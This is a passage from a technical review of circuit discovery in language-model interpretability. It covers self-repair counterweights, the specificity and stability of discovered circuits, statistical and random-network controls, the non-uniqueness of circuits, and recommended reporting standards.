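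The researchers changed these core neurons gradually, from their values on a statement to their values on its partner with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later neurons and other small components supported the right verdict. Within this range, the contribution of a component r was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The core neurons have their normal values at λ = 1, are halfway to the partner's values at λ = 0, and reach the partner's values at λ = −1. If own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model (λ = 1), opposing the right verdict, and 0.2 at λ = 0. An ablation that moves the core neurons to this halfway point would make the component look like a backup that had just become active, although it was responding to the core neurons all along. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

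Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten later heads tested also fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much self-repair is gradual. It agrees with the results of Gong and colleagues, whose backups contributed something before any name movers were removed and more as further ones were removed. But this evidence does not show that all backups work this way. The lines describe averages over many prompts, so they could look straight even if a component switched on at a different point for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and respond only to ablation.

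A circuit for the intact network should include counterweights because they affect its output. A circuit that omits them will favour the model's answer more strongly than the full model does. A component that has no effect on an output can be left out of an explanation of that output, but it matters for predicting what an edit will do. For example, someone who removes gender features from a classifier, as in SHIFT, needs to know whether other features will bring the bias back.

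Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also requires the circuit to include such backups, because it has to respond to removals as the full model does. Mueller adds that ignoring them could bias research as a whole, since models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A reasonable compromise is to mark silent backups separately in the circuit and state which removal activates each one.

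## Whether the circuits found are specific, stable and unique

A circuit can pass both ablation tests and still explain little. The model may need the same components for every task, a search on slightly different prompts may return a different set, or other circuits may pass the same tests.

### Whether removing a circuit harms only its own task

Li and Subramani measured this in five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

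For each example, they kept the top 10 per cent of components by EAP-IG or RelP score. A task's circuit S consists of the components that made this cut in at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy without R − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

R is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type. A second measure compares the task's own circuit with those of the other five tasks:

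specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the others

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right, 80 per cent without R and 20 per cent without S. Necessity is then (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67. If removing the other tasks' circuits also lowers addition to 20 per cent, the specificity gap is 0. The circuit is necessary for addition, but only because it contains parts that the model needs for everything, such as an MLP block that prepares tokens for later layers.

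The measured gaps, in percentage points of accuracy, depended on the size of the components:

| Components | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary for every task except Boolean logic, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm. Neuron circuits were much more specific, although removing the one for name completion didn't change accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma-2-2B. There, the gap between the harm from removing a task's own circuit and the harm from removing another task's was 28 per cent of the original accuracy, about the same as for neurons.

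In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Some overlap is unavoidable when the components are this large. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up over 90 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit containing a tenth of its 234 components would have 23. Two circuits that each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, chosen at random, would share about 20.

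Li and Subramani suggest that the circuits may also overlap because models reuse components across tasks, which could help them generalise. Low specificity does not make a circuit wrong, because a correct explanation of addition has to include the general steps that addition relies on. But such a circuit does not show what distinguishes addition from other tasks, and leaving out the shared components rarely solves this. Removing only the components exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

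### Whether the same components return

Li and Subramani also measured how much of a single example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the median was 89 per cent with EAP-IG and 78 per cent with RelP. For neurons it was about 4 per cent with either method, and for SAE features it was only slightly higher. The larger components therefore recur across examples but are not specific, while neurons and features are specific but vary.

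The low figure for neurons may exaggerate the variation. A tenth of Gemma-2-2B's neurons is about 24,000, and even the smallest circuits tested, at 1 per cent, would have about 2,400. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, so most neurons in such large sets probably have tiny effects, and their ranking can easily change.

The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

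Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the data instead. They searched for circuits of connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using name completion, subject-verb agreement and the Greater-Than task. When they repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same dataset, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which did not cover subject-verb agreement.

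Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean, and the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. Averaging over more inputs reduces the uncertainty. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 inputs is uncertain by about 10 per cent, which is enough to reorder connections near the threshold but not to exclude a strong one.

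Settings can change a circuit even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and ablates connections reduced the Greater-Than circuit from 28 connections to ten, only three of which were in the original. The name-completion circuits, which had 3 to 12 connections, varied just as much, but they are weaker evidence because none captured the behaviour. They all disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs.

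Circuits seem to change little when an instruction is slightly reworded. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 75 per cent. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent, and random circuits by less than 5 per cent.

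Changing a sentence's structure can matter more. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's name-completion circuits for single prompts fell into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports similar differences between sentence templates for three tasks in two small models. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

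The usual procedure would hide such differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that averaging scores over a dataset assumes the model handles every example the same way, and the search returns one circuit even when the model doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by grouping the prompts first and making a claim about each group. Some mechanisms, however, extend across very different texts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 finding by Ferrando and Costa-jussà that Gemma 2B's agreement circuit is highly consistent between English and Spanish.

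Circuits of SAE features have been tested more narrowly. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses such circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The edges of circuits found from two different samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and reduced the behaviour by similar amounts. Each vector averages the directions of many features, so it hardly depends on which edges the search found, and stable steering is therefore little evidence that the edges are right.

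*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The resulting graphs differed between prompts, but the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests that the graphs share a core set of features, although a random feature is an easy baseline to beat because most are inactive on any given prompt.

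### An agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" to find an unusually small circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Ten MLP neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. An attention head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last token, where eight neurons affect the choice of verb, though some of them work against the right one.

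Let G be the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. It was 3.48 in the intact model, and −3.48 when the researchers changed the subject's number but scored the same verbs. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered G to 0.76, and replacing them with values from the partner sentence lowered it to −2.29. This gives

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

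sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Yao and colleagues compared these scores with those from intervening on the whole region they had searched, which contains the same head and about 115,000 neurons. The whole region scored 83 per cent for necessity and 88 per cent for sufficiency, so the circuit has nearly the same effect with about one in 6,000 of the neurons.

This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than the one defined earlier, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. The 83 per cent result shows that the circuit can change which verb the model produces, but not that it could determine the verb on its own.

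The circuit also worked on sentences that played no part in the search:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used in the search) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural text from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the circuit does not depend on one template, although the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb. They also picked some of the neurons by hand, and they do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. Their search excluded a second head and neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some information about number. It also excluded the first MLP layer at the subject, because ablating that layer damages the model in general.

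Pythia-1B used a different circuit earlier in training. It had learned agreement by 2 per cent of the way through, but at that point two other heads carried the grammatical number and many more neurons took part. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the three leading heads at that stage were never the same as those at the end. A model's mechanism can therefore change while its behaviour stays stable, so researchers need to check a circuit again after further training.

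### Statistical tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Preserved behaviour.** The circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. The circuit fails if there is good evidence that its share lies outside 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Localisation.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
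- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from them. Removing any original connection should matter more than at least 90 per cent of these removals.

The tests covered six circuits of connections between heads and MLP blocks. Two came from models compiled from a known program, and researchers had traced the other four by hand.

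| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test did not detect a problem, and a test with a small sample is more likely to miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass the first two tests.

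A circuit can fail a test without being arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's scores better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The Greater-Than circuit could also lose about half its connections, and the name-completion circuit about a fifth, with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also found that removing the whole network could do less damage than removing only one of these two circuits. This happened when they replaced the removed values with values from paired inputs, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing every value makes the model process the paired input, whereas replacing only some mixes the two inputs and may produce a more extreme result.

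### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment with a similar problem, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper cites a 2025 finding that SAEs produce features that look interpretable in random transformers. A readable label is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

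The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies of a network scores as well as the trained network, p is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Random layers still pass on information from the words themselves, so a probe can succeed without any learned processing.

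Those experiments concern probes. Circuits need a different comparison because a random network hasn't learned to predict "are" after "The teachers". Its metric is about the same before and after full ablation, so calculating faithfulness means dividing by a difference close to zero. Researchers can instead check, as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC, whether the search also finds a small circuit that reproduces the random network's outputs. Even if it does, the circuit in the trained network could still be right.

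Beating a random network is also a weak test. The paper suggests stricter controls, such as randomising only one layer, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a behaviour has only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, then tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on every input.

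They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count values above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 0.7, it computes AND. Some of these conflicts arise because the interpretations allow each neuron only two values. The neuron in this example has three, which represent how many inputs are 1.

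The median number of explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer, which could mean that models with many tasks have fewer alternative explanations. However, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros and ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

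In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained masks over the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For name completion, this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, which shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt when all other connections were set to zero. Removing either one lowered the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to guessing.

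The model probably does not contain two independent mechanisms, though. Removing the second circuit leaves 1,062 of the first circuit's 1,158 connections in place, yet the network fails. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the first circuit works only when much of the rest of the network is inactive.

Some evidence suggests that the circuits share a crucial core. Twenty circuits found in this way all shared 11 connections, whereas random sets of the same size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name on over 90 per cent of prompts, and three of them were enough on 87 per cent. Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is indispensable, because they found working circuits without any of them when they searched separately for each order of the names.

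The three-connection circuit may also work differently from the full model. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the values of a single attention head, and then to the output. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, this head is one of the two that suppress the right name. Without inputs to its queries and keys, the head attends to every token about equally, so it probably suppresses the wrong name more because that name appears twice.

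### Stronger criteria or several valid circuits

One response to these results is to require that a circuit also match the network's output under interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case in which components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output, and preferring the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Setting A to 1 makes the network always output 1, but under the circuit {B} the output would still follow X. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

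Repeated searches also find more similar circuits when a circuit has to match more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues repeated a mask search on name completion from different random starts. When the circuit only had to produce the right name, the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, this rose to 0.34, though the circuits were still far from identical.

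*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that recorded activations and outputs generally cannot determine the effect of intervening on SAE features. Two networks can have the same activations and outputs on every recorded input but respond differently when an intervention moves the activations in a new direction. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and a method based on recorded activations ranks the features. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

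Gradients provide much of the missing information. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where removal had any effect. A linear fit to the activations was right in only 17 to 35 per cent of those cases.

The other response is to accept several valid circuits and judge them by how well they predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. This is reasonable when the circuits make the same predictions for the intended use, but they may not if that use is editing the model. In the A OR B example, a researcher who accepts {A} would expect removing A to stop the behaviour, but B would still produce it. Judging circuits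 by their use therefore still requires testing the interventions that use involves.

### What a report of a circuit should state

These studies suggest that a sound report should include:

- the version of the model, the inputs, the metric, the type of component, the replacement value and the part of the network that the tests cover;
- the attribution method and its settings, and any components that the researchers chose by hand;
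- sufficiency and necessity on new examples, alongside results for matched random sets;
- the damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks;
- the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 resamples of the data, for which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8;
- how much the circuit changes with other templates and attribution methods, and the kinds of input on which it fails;
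- the result of the same search on a randomised network or another suitable control;
- any other circuits that pass the same tests, and the interventions that could distinguish between them.
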